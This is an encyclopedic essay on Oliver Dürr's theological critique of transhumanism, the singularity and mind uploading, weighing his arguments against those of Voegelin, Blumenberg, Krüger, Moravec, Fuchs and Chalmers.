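# Oliver Dürr on superintelligence, the singularity and mind uploading as secular eschatology

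## Oliver Dürr and the ideas he criticises

Oliver Dürr is a Swiss theologian who writes about the hopes people attach to technology. Some technologists expect machines to surpass human intelligence within decades, and some of them expect to escape death by moving their minds into computers. Dürr argues that these people still hope for salvation and resurrection, as Christians do, but expect them from engineering instead of God. He also argues that engineering cannot provide either.

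Eschatology is the branch of theology that deals with the end of history, death, judgement, resurrection and final salvation. In *Homo Novus*, his main work on the subject, Dürr (2021) complains that theologians, especially in the German-speaking countries, have said little about technology from an eschatological perspective. He wants a "theology of technology" (*Techniktheologie*) to fill the gap.

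### Career and writings

Oliver Dürr was born in Biel, Switzerland, in 1993, according to RelBib's record *Dürr, Oliver 1993-*. He studied theology and history at the University of Fribourg and received his doctorate in theology there in 2021. According to the University of Fribourg's page *Dr. Oliver Dürr*, he has directed its Center for Faith & Society since 2024. Since 2023 he has also been working at the University of Zurich towards a habilitation, the further qualification that German-speaking universities traditionally expect of future professors. He leads a research project in Fribourg called "Contesting Computer-Anthropologies", according to the University of Zurich's page *Oliver Dürr*. He uses "computer anthropology" to mean any account that models human beings on the computer. The McDonald Centre in Oxford lists him as a senior fellow.

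*Homo Novus* is Dürr's doctoral thesis, lightly revised and free to read online. The title means "new man", and Dürr chose the Latin for its political overtones. In ancient Rome, a *homo novus* was a politician without distinguished ancestors, who had to rise through achievement and hard work rather than inherit his position. Dürr sees something similar in people who set out to remake the human being through scientific effort, in defiance of the Christian God and the church. The subtitle includes his coinage *Vollendlichkeit*, which combines the German words for "completion" and "finitude". It refers to the hope that finite creatures will find completion while remaining finite, and he translates it as "perfected finitude".

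Dürr (2023) followed with a shorter book for general readers, *Transhumanismus*, whose full title translates as "Transhumanism: Dream or Nightmare?". His two theses are that today's transhumanists have not managed to separate themselves from the history of eugenics, and that a Christian theology of technology can adopt their good aims without their view of the human being. He insists that he does not oppose science or medicine. He writes that transhumanism is one of several interpretations of technical progress, and that nobody needs to be a transhumanist to want to relieve suffering. *Challenging transhumanism's quest to optimise our future*, an essay he wrote the same year for the online magazine *Seen & Unseen*, gives a short version of the argument in English.

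His work has since moved closer to AI itself. Dürr's *Publikationsliste* (2024) includes two co-written articles from 2023, one proposing a programme of work on deep learning for the humanities and one on meaning and the limits of computer language processing. It also announces a collection on computer anthropologies for 2024 and a journal issue on technology and the doctrine of the Trinity for 2025. In a second *Seen & Unseen* essay, *Here's why AI needs a theology of tech*, Dürr starts from the observation that people begin to doubt themselves as AI takes on tasks that only humans used to do.

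In April 2026 Dürr spoke to the ethics advisory board of the Community of Protestant Churches in Europe (CPCE). According to the CPCE's report, *AI, Responsibility, and the Church's Role in Protecting Human Relationships* (2026), he granted that AI is useful in many areas and said that behind the promises and fears are statistical models that produce plausible responses. He stressed the near-term danger of companies that earn money from relationship bots and make young people emotionally dependent on them. His statistical description explains how such systems produce answers but does not settle how capable they can become. His case against transhumanism does not require him to predict that, because it criticises what people hope for from such machines.

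### The vocabulary and four of its authors

Transhumanism is the programme of using technology to overcome human limits, including death. Dürr sees its deepest motive as a wish for freedom, which transhumanists call "morphological freedom", the right to change one's own body and mind as one likes. Death is the hardest limit on that freedom. The futurist Fereidoun Esfandiary, who renamed himself FM-2030, put it this way: "Death is Zero freedom." Dürr notes that most transhumanists want to lengthen the healthy part of life, since extra decades of decline would add nothing to a person's freedom.

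A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the best-known book on the idea, *Superintelligence* (2014), which is largely about the dangers of building one. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, now called Humanity+, in 1998.

The singularity is a predicted point at which technical progress, driven by machines smarter than people, changes life in ways no one can foresee. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the idea in a short magazine essay in 1983 and developed it in a longer one ten years later. The term comes from the physics of black holes. Vinge suggested several ways the singularity might happen. Computers or large networks of them might "wake up", people might join themselves so closely to computers that the pair counted as superhuman, or biologists might raise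 human intelligence directly. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who went to work for Google, brought the idea to a mass audience in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He expects people to merge with their technology and to live as long as they wish.

Mind uploading means copying or transferring a person's mind from the brain to a computer so that the person lives on there. Dürr's source for its boldest form is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in *Mind Children* (1988) looks forward to a "postbiological" world in which intelligent machines succeed us as our offspring. In the English essay, Dürr says this kind of immortality is possible only if a person is nothing more than the sum of the information processes in the brain and somebody keeps the computers running.

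None of these ideas entails the others. Superintelligence could arrive even if mind uploading is impossible, and a civilisation might gradually learn to upload minds without going through a singularity. Dürr treats the ideas together because the same writers tend to hold them all, and because he thinks they rest on a single picture of the human being.

### One name for two hopes

German-language writers usually distinguish transhumanism, the project of improving human beings, from technological posthumanism, the expectation that artificial successors will replace them. Dürr calls both "transhumanism", partly to keep a different kind of posthumanism out of the discussion. That posthumanism is a school of cultural theory whose early texts include Donna Haraway's writing on cyborgs. It criticises the idea that humans stand at the centre of things and is not concerned with conquering death.

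His other reason is the prefix "trans-", which can refer to *transforming* the human being, as the improvers want, or to *transcending* it, in the sense of leaving it behind. Dürr thinks the movement slides from one meaning to the other. In the movement's own terms, technology first enhances a human, who becomes a cyborg by fusing with it, then a "transhuman" on the border of the species, and finally something posthuman. Writers in the movement disagree about where one stage ends and the next begins, and many insist that it will still be "we" who live on after the last one.

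The broad label covers very different hopes, as Bostrom's own definition of a posthuman shows. He defines a posthuman as any being with at least one general capacity, such as staying healthy, thinking or feeling, far beyond what a present-day human could reach without new technology. A two-hundred-year-old woman in perfect health would qualify. Someone who hopes for a life like hers, rather than for machines to succeed humans, might reasonably object to sharing a label with Moravec.

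Dürr partly answers this by saying that he is classifying statements and aims, so a person may be a transhumanist on one point and not on another. He also confines his criticism to the secular, materialist version of the programme, although there are Christian transhumanists, such as the philosopher Benedikt Paul Göcke. A central thesis of his book is that transhumanism, if followed through on its own assumptions, must lead to a posthumanism that abolishes the human. The common name is justified if he can prove that, but otherwise it is only a convenience, and arguments against Moravec don't automatically count against people who want a longer and healthier old age.

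### Two routes past death

Within the broad category Dürr separates two routes by the material in which the improved being is to live.

The biological route keeps the carbon-based body and repairs or upgrades it with drugs, gene technology, prostheses and molecular-scale machines. Dürr's example in the English essay is the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and his idea of a "longevity escape velocity", which requires no cure for ageing, only a series of treatments that each add more years of life than the next takes to develop. Suppose the first therapy gives a sixty-year-old twenty more healthy years, and researchers take fifteen years to find the next. If that therapy again adds more time than its successor takes to develop, the patient stays ahead of death by old age for as long as the series continues. The idea depends on research keeping that pace, which the arithmetic doesn't guarantee,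 and accidents would still kill people.

The post-biological route gives up the body. Its supporters look to silicon, software, robotics and AI research, and they think of the mind as a program that happens to be running on a brain. Dürr sees a threat in this view as well as a promise. If people are biological computers, they are competing with digital computers that keep getting more powerful, and those who want a place in the future had better merge with the machines. Uploading is the final stage of that merger. Moravec, though, is less interested in saving today's humans than in the intelligences that come after them, and urgent questions for living people, such as how to treat their illnesses, tend to get little attention.

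In *Homo Novus* Dürr admits that the division has limited use. Someone who believes that a person and a program are both fundamentally information has little reason to draw a sharp line between human and robot. The routes can also lead to the same result, since an enhanced human might eventually upload, and engineers might reconstruct a brain from outside. But some supporters of the biological route intend to stay biological. David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, imagines a vast growth of intelligence in beings who always keep a biological core. His position is hard to reconcile with the claim that the whole movement drifts towards abolishing the human.

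### The argument in outline

Dürr's argument has four steps, and the first concerns religion. Many transhumanists firmly reject that word for their beliefs. Dürr responds by using the Latin *religio* in a special sense, for an outlook that goes beyond collecting facts, contains an element of faith, rests on a decision and leads to a programme for reshaping the world. He adds that such an outlook always includes some hope about how things will end. Following the political philosopher Eric Voegelin, who applied the language of religion to political movements in 1938, he calls transhumanism an "inner-worldly" *religio*, meaning that it functions as a religion but recognises nothing beyond the world.

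He then turns to the picture of the human being that makes this hope believable. Ancient and medieval thinkers spoke of a body with a soul. Early modern science came to see the body as a machine, and the computer age has come to see that machine as structured information. Dürr uses the term "information monism" for the resulting view that everything, including the mind, consists of information. He made the same charge in a journal article, *They shout, "Peace! Peace!", But There Is no Peace* (2021), where he describes transhumanism as driven by an "informationalistic" idea of a completely controllable world. Combined with the belief that evolution replaces less efficient systems with more efficient ones, this view makes the human being a stage to pass through.

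The third step leads to the singularity, where Dürr thinks the hope becomes political. People who face more technical choices than they can handle are tempted to hand them over to an artificial intelligence that seems neutral. He compares this to the bargain in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651), in which subjects accept an absolute ruler in return for the protection of their lives. He considers this neutrality an illusion, because somebody has to program the machine.

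Dürr finally argues that this kind of salvation cannot arrive. Transhumanists promise each individual unlimited freedom over his or her own life, but abolishing death would require total control over nature. Because human beings are part of nature, the people who were supposed to be free would themselves be controlled. Transhumanists also ask people to take charge of evolution while describing them as products of chance and natural law, which in Dürr's view leaves nobody free to take charge. Both points are open to dispute. The first applies most strongly to those who want to abolish death entirely, and much less to those who would be content with another fifty years. Against the second, many philosophers hold that a choice can be free even though it has causes.

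Dürr illustrates the same idea in the English essay with a more everyday example. When he builds a sandcastle with his small children, making the work more efficient would mean sending them away, but the point is to build it together. He thinks much of what makes a future worth wanting is like this and doesn't need optimising.

Readers can assess Dürr's charge of contradiction without sharing his faith. But his alternative to the transhumanist hope, perfected finitude, presupposes a creator who completes creatures without taking away their limits. Dürr devotes part of the book to the difficulty of making this view intelligible to people who start from a different worldview.

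## Why Dürr calls transhumanism a religion

Dürr argues that an outlook functions as a religion if it offers a history that leads to salvation, a programme for bringing that salvation about and a standard for judging progress towards it. He finds all three in transhumanism. The philosopher Russell Blackford says transhumanism is not a religion, because most of its supporters hold a purely secular view of the world, but Dürr thinks the label fits anyway. Dürr also claims that transhumanist hopes are Christian hopes in altered form, which is a historical claim and needs historical evidence.

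### What Dürr takes from Voegelin

Some scholars define religion by its content, such as belief in God or in a reality beyond the world. Others define it by its function, meaning what it does for people and societies. Dürr takes the functional approach, and is willing to call something outside the churches religious to the extent that it does for people what religion has done.

Dürr uses Voegelin's *Die politischen Religionen* (1938) to explain how transhumanism can be a religion. Voegelin traced religion to the experience of being a creature whose existence is uncertain. People look beyond themselves for something that answers this uncertainty, and what they find becomes the most real thing there is to them. They then rearrange the rest of the world and its values around it. In an inner-worldly religion, this supreme reality is a part of the world, such as a nation or a class. Dürr thinks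 transhumanists find it in technology and in the godlike humanity that technology is supposed to produce.

One of Dürr's best examples is a sermon that predates transhumanism, *Man's Redemption of Man*, which the Canadian physician William Osler preached in 1910. Osler praised the discovery of anaesthesia, recalling the day in October 1846 when doctors in Boston demonstrated it on a patient. He declared that it had fulfilled a prophecy from the Book of Revelation: "neither shall there be any more pain". Dürr points out that the same verse also promises an end to death, which Osler left out. A doctor in 1910 could claim a victory over pain but not over death, which transhumanists now hope to end as well.

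### A history, a programme and a standard

The English biologist Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its modern name, needs little interpretation from Dürr because he described it in religious terms himself. Huxley thought religion was chiefly about people's attitude to their destiny, and he wanted to take that subject away from the churches. In 1923 he wrote that evolution had produced a creature, the human being, that could take over as its "trustee and director". In 1957 he called this role humanity's "inescapable destiny" and ended the same essay with the creed "I believe in transhumanism". He wrote that once enough people could say this, the species would be on the threshold of a new kind of existence.

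The philosopher Max More, who led a group called the Extropians from the late 1980s, is more hostile to religion. In a 1990 essay he called God a primitive notion that humanity's "endless expansion into higher forms" should replace. He wrote that religious people seek communion with a superior being, while extropians seek their own growth. Dürr takes the idea of replacing God literally. If expansion is to replace God, people have to be able to draw on it for some of what they got from God, including a sense of where history is going and what they should do about it.

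Transhumanism's programme of action is to lengthen healthy life through research, medicine and politics. Dürr draws on Michel Foucault, who argued that the modern state took over the church's pastoral work and turned salvation into health, welfare and security. Foucault used "biopolitics" to mean politics that manages the biological life of a population, so Dürr calls transhumanism a "biopolitical *religio*". He adds that for people who think death ends everything, each extra second of healthy life becomes a kind of sacrament, a sign that salvation is under way. The metaphor is Dürr's, and he quotes no transhumanist who talks about life extension in this way.

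Dürr cites the *Transhumanist Declaration* as evidence that transhumanism has a standard of progress: "Although all progress is change, not all change is progress." He argues that a strict materialist can speak only of changes in the state of the world, so anyone who calls some changes better must be using a standard from outside materialism. He identifies the transhumanist standard as a utilitarian concern for well-being, combined with the belief that people should overcome every limit.

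This is the weakest part of the case. Almost everyone ranks some changes above others, and a nurse doesn't need a theory of history to want a patient to be free of pain. Dürr doesn't settle here the old dispute in moral philosophy over whether materialists are entitled to such preferences.

### Perfection without a final state

Voegelin's theory fits transhumanism badly in one respect. In a later book, *The New Science of Politics*, he argued that Christian faith is hard to live with because it offers no certainty. People who wanted more certainty about salvation therefore moved it into history, where they could hope to see and control it. Dürr calls this "immanentisation". Voegelin, who was thinking of communism, thought the result was a belief that revolution could transform human nature and bring about a final state of perfection.

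More writes, "Transhumanism is about continual improvement, not perfection or paradise." He coined the word "extropia" as an alternative to "utopia", and he objects that utopias are unrealistic and never change.

Dürr replies that a utopia needn't be a fantasy, since Thomas More, who invented the word in 1516, described a commonwealth that was not wholly out of reach of the English politics of his day. To allow for change, Dürr alters Voegelin's formula, replacing a *state* of perfection with a never-ending *process* of perfection, and calls transhumanism a "dynamic utopia of progress". He finds a Christian precedent in Gregory of Nyssa, a fourth-century bishop who taught that the blessed go on growing for ever in God's eternity.

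Gregory is a good counterexample to More's assumption that believers look forward to some finished condition. But changing the formula also affects the warning Voegelin attached to it. Voegelin feared that activists who believed they were about to establish the realm of freedom would instead set up an all-powerful state that crushed resistance. People who expect no final victory have less reason to demand emergency powers to win it, but they also have no date at which the sacrifices stop. Dürr worries about this second danger, because he thinks transhumanists will always have to sacrifice present life to future survival. He can therefore keep a version of Voegelin's warning, but he needs his own evidence for it, because Voegelin's came from movements that promised an end.

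### How much the definition lets in

Marxism easily passes Dürr's test, as Voegelin would have wanted, but so does much of ordinary politics. A social democrat might believe that societies tend to become more equal, campaign for reforms that would help this happen, and check the poverty figures every year. She has an account of history, a programme and a standard, and she also has a form of salvation if "salvation" can mean health and security.

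The sociologist Detlef Pollack reports that the most common objection to functional definitions of religion is that they include things nobody normally calls religious. Dürr quotes him in a footnote and replies that he wants the wider scope in the case of transhumanism. He wants to compare transhumanism's hopes with Christian ones so that the differences become visible, not to decide whether it is a genuine religion.

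That is a reasonable use of a definition, but it makes the label much less damaging. Max More says that transhumanism "fulfills some of the same functions as a religion", and Humanity+ grants nearly the same in its *Transhumanist FAQ*. Both deny only that this makes it a religion, since it involves no higher power and no faith. If Dürr means only that transhumanism serves some of the functions of a religion, they disagree with him only about the word.

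Dürr can still dispute More's claim that transhumanism does without faith. He borrows another remark from Osler, that medicine rests on "faith in the doctor and his drugs and his methods", and argues that transhumanists extend this trust to powers medicine doesn't yet have. Some plainly do, such as FM-2030, who wrote in 1989 that anyone still alive in 2030 would be able to live indefinitely. But More could fairly say that this confidence differs from faith in God, because a dated prediction can publicly fail, and a transhumanist can then change the date or give up the belief.

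Dürr also uses "religion" in a narrower, harsher sense, which he takes from the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. In this sense, people are religious when they give up the present, finite world for the sake of something infinite. Dürr thinks transhumanism is religious in this way too, and here the word is an accusation. It doesn't apply to the social democrat, and it doesn't obviously apply to people who take or develop drugs against ageing. It fits mainly those who, like Moravec, look forward to our replacement, whereas the broad sense covers the whole movement without accusing anyone. Dürr doesn't always make clear which sense he is using.

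### From Dante to FM-2030

Dürr begins his case for a Christian origin with the history of a word. In the first canto of the *Paradiso*, Dante looks at Beatrice, his guide through heaven, and feels himself changing. He compares himself to Glaucus, who in Greek myth ate a herb and became a sea god. No existing word describes the experience, so Dante invents the verb *trasumanar*, meaning roughly "to pass beyond the human". Dürr follows scholars who think Dante's real model was the apostle Paul, who wrote of a man caught up into the third heaven. The change is a gift of grace and takes place within an order God has created.

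Henry Francis Cary translated the phrase into English in 1814 as "trans-human change". In 1940 William Douw Lighthall, probably with Cary's version in mind, wrote of "Paul's transhumanism" in an essay that tried to combine cosmic evolution with Christianity. Huxley used the word for his own philosophy in a 1951 lecture. Dürr, following the historians Peter Harrison and Joseph Wolyniak, corrects the many accounts that date this use to 1957.

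Huxley changed the term's meaning. He rejected a personal God but kept a kind of pantheism, a reverence for the cosmic process in which humans had become the leading part. He wanted science and politics, including eugenics, to do what grace had done for Dante. Even so, he wanted "man remaining man, but transcending himself".

FM-2030 dropped most of the religious framework that remained. His manifesto *Up-Wingers* (1973) proposed replacing the politics of left and right with a politics of "up", and treated death as a more urgent problem than poverty or injustice. In *Are You a Transhuman?* (1989) he described transhumans as the first signs of new evolutionary beings. Dürr finds almost no reflection on the nature of the world in these books, only horror at death and the will to fight it. He sees the whole sequence as immanentisation in stages, in which God's work first becomes humanity's work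 within a sacred cosmos and then a technical struggle against death.

The sequence is a good account of how the word changed meaning, but it doesn't establish that one set of hopes produced the next. Dürr offers no evidence that Huxley got the word from Lighthall, and More says that he was the first to use it for a transhumanist philosophy. Dürr calls the closeness of More's ideas to Huxley's "astonishing" and suspects, perhaps rightly, that More wanted to distance himself from eugenics.

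### Does likeness prove descent?

People in very different cultures have hoped to escape death. In the *Epic of Gilgamesh*, which is far older than Christianity, the hero dives to the bottom of the sea for a plant that restores youth. Dürr himself agrees with the historian Otto Hansmann that the wish to improve human beings is as old as humanity. So the transhumanist hope could resemble the Christian one because it was inherited from it, or because both respond to the fact that everybody dies.

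Philosophers have argued since the middle of the twentieth century about whether modern ideas of history come from theology. Karl Löwith claimed that the modern philosophy of history depends entirely on it. In his account, people had to learn from the Bible to see history as a story of salvation before they could believe that history as a whole was moving towards fulfilment, and modern thinkers then kept the story but removed God from it.

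Hans Blumenberg rejected this in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (1966). He argued that believers in the last judgement expect an event that breaks into history from outside, whereas believers in progress extend into the future something they can already observe, such as the growth of scientific knowledge. Where modern ideas do look like theological ones, he often explained the likeness by a shared question. Christianity had taught people to ask what history as a whole was for, and they kept asking after its answer lost authority. Modern thinkers then stretched their own idea of progress to answer the question. Blumenberg also thought the word "secularisation" implied that the modern age had stolen its ideas from Christianity, and he disliked that suggestion.

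Dürr gives Blumenberg one sentence and a footnote that refers to Löwith's reply. He then says the dispute assumes a clean separation between theological and secular thought, which he doubts anyone can maintain for transhumanism. Ideas have moved in both directions. He adds that his concept of *religio* is about what an outlook does today, and much less about where it came from or whether it is legitimate.

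This approach avoids Blumenberg's objection without answering it. Dürr also doesn't stick to the approach, and later in the same chapter he returns to Löwith's thesis. He writes that we *must* understand transhumanism as a secularised continuation of religious concerns, and warns that it will not escape its contradictions until it recognises its theological roots. Dürr also provides an argument for Blumenberg's view. He borrows from the theologian Jürgen Moltmann a distinction between the future that develops out of what already exists (*futurum*) and the future that comes to the world from God (*adventus*), and says that transhumanists know only the first. Blumenberg used nearly the same distinction to show that progress is not eschatology in disguise.

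Oliver Krüger, a scholar of religion whose history of these movements Dürr often cites, criticised Dürr's account on other grounds in 2024. Krüger agrees that transhumanism borrows from religion, but thinks Dürr looks for the borrowings in the wrong people. Huxley, FM-2030 and More were all critics of religion. Dürr omits the physicist Frank Tipler, who argued in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994) that the universe is developing towards an "Omega Point", which he identified with God. Tipler took the idea from Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Krüger finds much the same scheme of cosmic evolution in Kurzweil, who doesn't say where he got it. Krüger also doubts that Huxley belongs in the history of transhumanism, and thinks later transhumanists adopted him as an ancestor.

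Krüger objects more broadly to the opposition between religious and secular time. Löwith and Blumenberg disagreed about where the idea of progress came from, but both treated it as different from providence. Krüger points to eighteenth-century British thinkers such as Joseph Priestley, a chemist and clergyman, who saw scientific progress as God's plan being carried out through human effort. They didn't need to turn a religious hope into a secular one because they saw the two as the same. Krüger therefore prefers the framework of "multiple temporalities", taken from Lorenz Trein and Helge Jordheim, in which religious and secular pictures of the future coexist and influence each other. He suspects that both secular transhumanists and theologians like Dürr have an interest in keeping these pictures apart, since each side defines itself against the other.

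Dürr has a partial defence. He limits his study to secular transhumanism, mentions Teilhard in a footnote, and accepts that nobody can neatly separate the religious from the secular. But his book contrasts a true hope with a substitute, and Tipler would have been hard to fit into that contrast. Tipler would also have been better evidence than Huxley that transhumanism descends from religion, because he names his religious source.

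### Two ways of saving finite creatures

Dürr admits that the churches helped to create transhumanism, their rival. Many Christians came to think of salvation as a private matter for the soul, which leaves the body at death and goes to a heaven unconnected with history. Dürr quotes Moltmann's remark that hope emigrated from the church, and he thinks transhumanists began to offer the hope that the church had lost.

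Dürr takes the strongest form of the transhumanists' complaint about religion from Martin Hägglund, a philosopher who is not a transhumanist. In *This Life*, Hägglund argues that religious people devalue finite life because they treat eternity as the higher form of existence. He wants people to live longer and better but not for ever, since he believes that we can care about things only because we can lose them. Dürr concedes that some Christian groups have withdrawn from the world in the way Hägglund describes, but denies that faith in God requires it. He says that believers remain responsible for the world but are less tempted to save it by force, because they do not carry the *final* responsibility for saving it.

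The Christian hope that Dürr defends is bodily. He follows Moltmann and the biblical scholar N. T. Wright, who hold that God will not discard this world and make another but will transform the one that exists. Jesus's resurrection is their model, because the risen Christ is the same person who was crucified. Dürr sums up the principle with a sentence from Thomas Aquinas: grace does not abolish nature but perfects it. Human beings have a part in this, so salvation is not simply something that happens to them, but they cannot produce it themselves. Transhumanists have only human means, and perhaps those of intelligent machines. With these they can postpone death again and again, but a postponed death can still come. (Supporters of mind uploading hope for something closer to a resurrection.)

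Dürr uses the phrase "perfected finitude" to say that the risen person of Christian hope remains finite. Hägglund defines a finite being as one that depends on others and lives in relation to death, but the risen person no longer faces death. Dürr must therefore mean that she still depends on God and on others, and still has a particular body and history. Christians and transhumanists therefore agree that death should end, but they disagree about dependence, which More wants to outgrow and Dürr thinks is part of what makes a creature's life good. Dürr can state this disagreement without a theory of secularisation.

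Buchs (2024), in a review that shares the book's title, *Homo Novus. Vollendlichkeit im Zeitalter des Transhumanismus*, thinks Dürr's comparison of the transhumanist and Christian promises of salvation succeeds because it shows what follows from each side's assumptions about the world and the human being. He also praises the range of Dürr's reading, both in transhumanist writing and across the Christian confessions. But he finds the argument repetitive, and he notes that Dürr describes transhumanism in the chapter where he promises to define it. He also objects that Dürr never sets out his concept of nature directly and gives a thin account of the Christian understanding of the person. This last objection is the most serious for perfected finitude, because Dürr promises that God completes the same person who dies, and so he needs to explain what makes her the same person.

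## Mind uploading and the view of the mind as information

People who hope to upload their minds think a person is a pattern of information and survives as the same person wherever that pattern continues. In chapter 7 of *Homo Novus*, Dürr explains in three steps how people went from seeing the body as a machine to seeing themselves as replaceable information.

### From living body to machine

René Descartes described the human body as a machine in a treatise he presented as fiction. He attributed thinking to a separate soul, but said that we don't need a soul to explain involuntary movements, just as we don't need one to explain how a clock shows the time. He also hoped that understanding the body would help slow ageing. A century later, the physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie rejected the separate soul and declared in *L'homme machine* that the universe contains only one substance, in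 various forms.

Dürr follows the medical ethicist Jeffrey Bishop in arguing that anatomists then made the corpse their standard for understanding the body. Xavier Bichat defined life as the set of functions that resist death. Claude Bernard called the organism a living machine, and he poisoned and cut open live animals to learn how it worked. Dürr thinks violence is inherent in the method, because people who want complete control over life have to take it apart, and will eventually take themselves apart too.

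Bernard's cruelty doesn't show that he was wrong about physiology. A pacemaker works because the heart is, among other things, a pump. Dürr's actual objection is to La Mettrie's further claim that a human being is *only* a machine, which medicine doesn't need.

### From machine to information

Critics often accuse transhumanists of believing, like Descartes, in a mind that can exist without a body. Dürr thinks this accusation is mostly mistaken. Max More reports that nearly all transhumanists call themselves materialists, physicalists or functionalists. They expect an uploaded mind to need hardware, though not any particular hardware.

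Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for instance, is the state that injury typically causes and that leads to distress and attempts to escape. Nerve cells play this role in human beings, but functionalists hold that another material could too. Dürr notes that functionalism does not imply any view about what the world consists of. The philosopher Hilary Putnam, who made functionalism famous and later gave it up, pointed out that even a believer in immaterial souls could accept it.

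Dürr traces the transhumanists' version to cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things, which Norbert Wiener founded in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system compares its present state with a target and corrects the difference. James Watt's steam engine of 1788 had a governor that slowed it when it ran too fast, and the body regulates its temperature in a similar way. Also in the 1940s, Claude Shannon worked out how to measure and transmit information without considering its meaning. Wiener and his colleagues studied how systems behave without settling what they are. Dürr thinks this approach still eroded the distinction between organisms and machines, and he calls cybernetics the midwife of information monism.

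Dürr's clearest example of information monism comes from Gregory Paul and Earl Cox, who write that whatever happens in the universe "is all information". Kurzweil comes close when he says it is "not unreasonable" to treat patterns as a fundamental reality. But More's report mentions only materialism, physicalism and functionalism, so Dürr has better evidence that transhumanists are functionalists than that they think everything is information. In his English essay, Dürr writes that the idea has a practical attraction, because if a human being is an algorithm, engineers can in principle solve all human problems.

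Patternism applies this way of thinking to the person. "I regard myself as a 'patternist'," Kurzweil writes in *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasons that the body constantly replaces its matter while the person remains, so the person must be the pattern and not the matter. James Hughes, a transhumanist sociologist, calls this the dominant view in the movement, although he thinks the self is an illusion.

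### Moravec's operation

The biologist George Martin proposed in 1971 that future scientists might read the information out of frozen brains into computers. The best-known version of mind uploading is the operation that Moravec describes in *Mind Children*. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a conscious patient, scans a thin layer of brain tissue and writes a program that imitates what those cells do. The patient can press a button to switch between the tissue and the program and check that nothing feels different. When the patient is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection to the program permanent, removes the redundant tissue and moves on to the next layer. In the end the skull is empty and the patient's mind is running on a computer, which the surgeon connects to a new body.

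On one view Moravec describes, a person is the stuff of a particular body, so the patient has died. He prefers the view he calls "pattern-identity", that the essence of a person is the pattern and the process going on in the head and body. If the process continues, he writes, "I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

The story is persuasive because the patient never notices a loss. But Moravec stipulates that each program does exactly what the tissue did, including producing the patient's report that everything feels normal. The patient would therefore press the button and say the same thing whether or not their experience had changed.

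### The case for uploading and Dürr's objections

The argument behind the operation has five premises.

1. The brain is a material object, and the laws of physics describe how material objects behave.
2. A computer can model the laws of physics, so a computer can model the behaviour of a brain.
3. Mental states depend only on their causal roles, so a computer that reproduces those roles thinks and feels as the brain did.
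4. Everything that makes someone the person she is lies in her brain.
5. A person survives if the pattern of her mind does.

The computer scientist Ralph Merkle gives the first two premises as a complete proof, ending with "Q. E. D." Dürr calls this a behaviourist version of the argument because Merkle doesn't mention the mind.

Dürr accepts that brains are physical but denies that physics explains everything about them. He regards the claim that it does as a worldview, not a scientific result. But Merkle needs only the weaker claim that physics predicts what brain cells do. Someone who believes in a soul can accept that, unless they think the soul changes what the cells do.

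Dürr's main objection to the computer model is that transhumanists confuse models with reality. A computer divides the world into discrete units and has limited memory, whereas the world, he says, seems to have no limit to its detail. The most accurate model of reality will therefore always be reality itself. That may be true, but an upload doesn't have to be perfect. Brains change with coffee and sleep, and people survive these changes, so a copy that differed by no more than this might be good enough. The philosopher John Searle made a version of the objection that is harder to answer. He remarked that a computer simulation of a storm doesn't make anyone wet. Functionalists reply that some simulations do reproduce the real thing, since a simulated calculator really adds. The dispute is then about whether a simulated mind would also be a real one.

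Dürr takes his objection to premise 3 from Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher. Fuchs argues that information exists only where someone understands something. Marks on a disk are only potential information until a person reads them. He concludes that a computer processes information only from the point of view of its users, and that information processing therefore can't explain understanding. This is a good argument against people who treat bits as the raw material of minds. It is less effective against functionalists, who can describe an upload entirely in terms of causes, without using the word "information". It also can't show that an upload would lack a point of view, because if the upload were conscious, it would itself be someone who could understand.

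Fuchs also rejects premise 4. He says it is a mistake to claim that the brain thinks or decides, because the brain is only part of the organism and only the whole person does these things. Supporters of uploading can reply that a body could be simulated too, and Moravec has already conceded much of the point. In the essay *Pigs in Cyberspace*, written a few years after *Mind Children*, he observes that people begin to hallucinate after some hours without bodily sensation, and he expects uploaded humans to need at least the illusion of a body.

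Drawing on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, Dürr finally argues that transhumanists assume that the mind is a computer but never demonstrate it. Dreyfus thought the deepest assumption of AI research was that the whole world can be analysed into facts that make sense without context. He was writing about programmers who tried to put human knowledge into explicit rules. Someone who copies a brain cell by cell doesn't have to find such rules, any more than a meteorologist has to believe that the atmosphere follows a program. But Dürr is right that functionalism remains unproven, since neither Merkle's physics nor Moravec's patient can establish it.

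Dürr is less convincing when he treats information monism as the foundation of the whole project. Uploading requires functionalism or something close to it, but not the claim that everything is information. Musicians can play the same melody on a piano or a violin, but that doesn't mean the instruments are made of melody. A reader could accept Dürr's whole case against information monism and still think that uploading might work.

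### Behaviour, consciousness and identity

Merkle's argument concerns only whether an upload would behave like the original person. Whether it would be conscious and whether it would be that person are separate questions, though the three are easy to confuse.

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) call a model a *simulation* if it matches a system's outputs, and an *emulation* if it does so by reproducing the causes inside the system. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It might imitate her style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would find the memory or report that it was missing. Moravec wants an emulation, so the charge of confusing imitation with reality applies much more strongly to chatbots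 of the dead than to his operation.

The philosopher David Chalmers offers the best argument that an emulation would also be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to signals exactly as the neurons did. If she ends up without consciousness, she must have lost it suddenly or gradually. A sudden loss would mean that a single neuron made the difference between a full inner life and none. A gradual loss would mean that at some stage she sincerely insisted her experiences were vivid when they were faint, and so was completely wrong about her own mind although her reasoning was intact. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible and concludes that her consciousness would survive.

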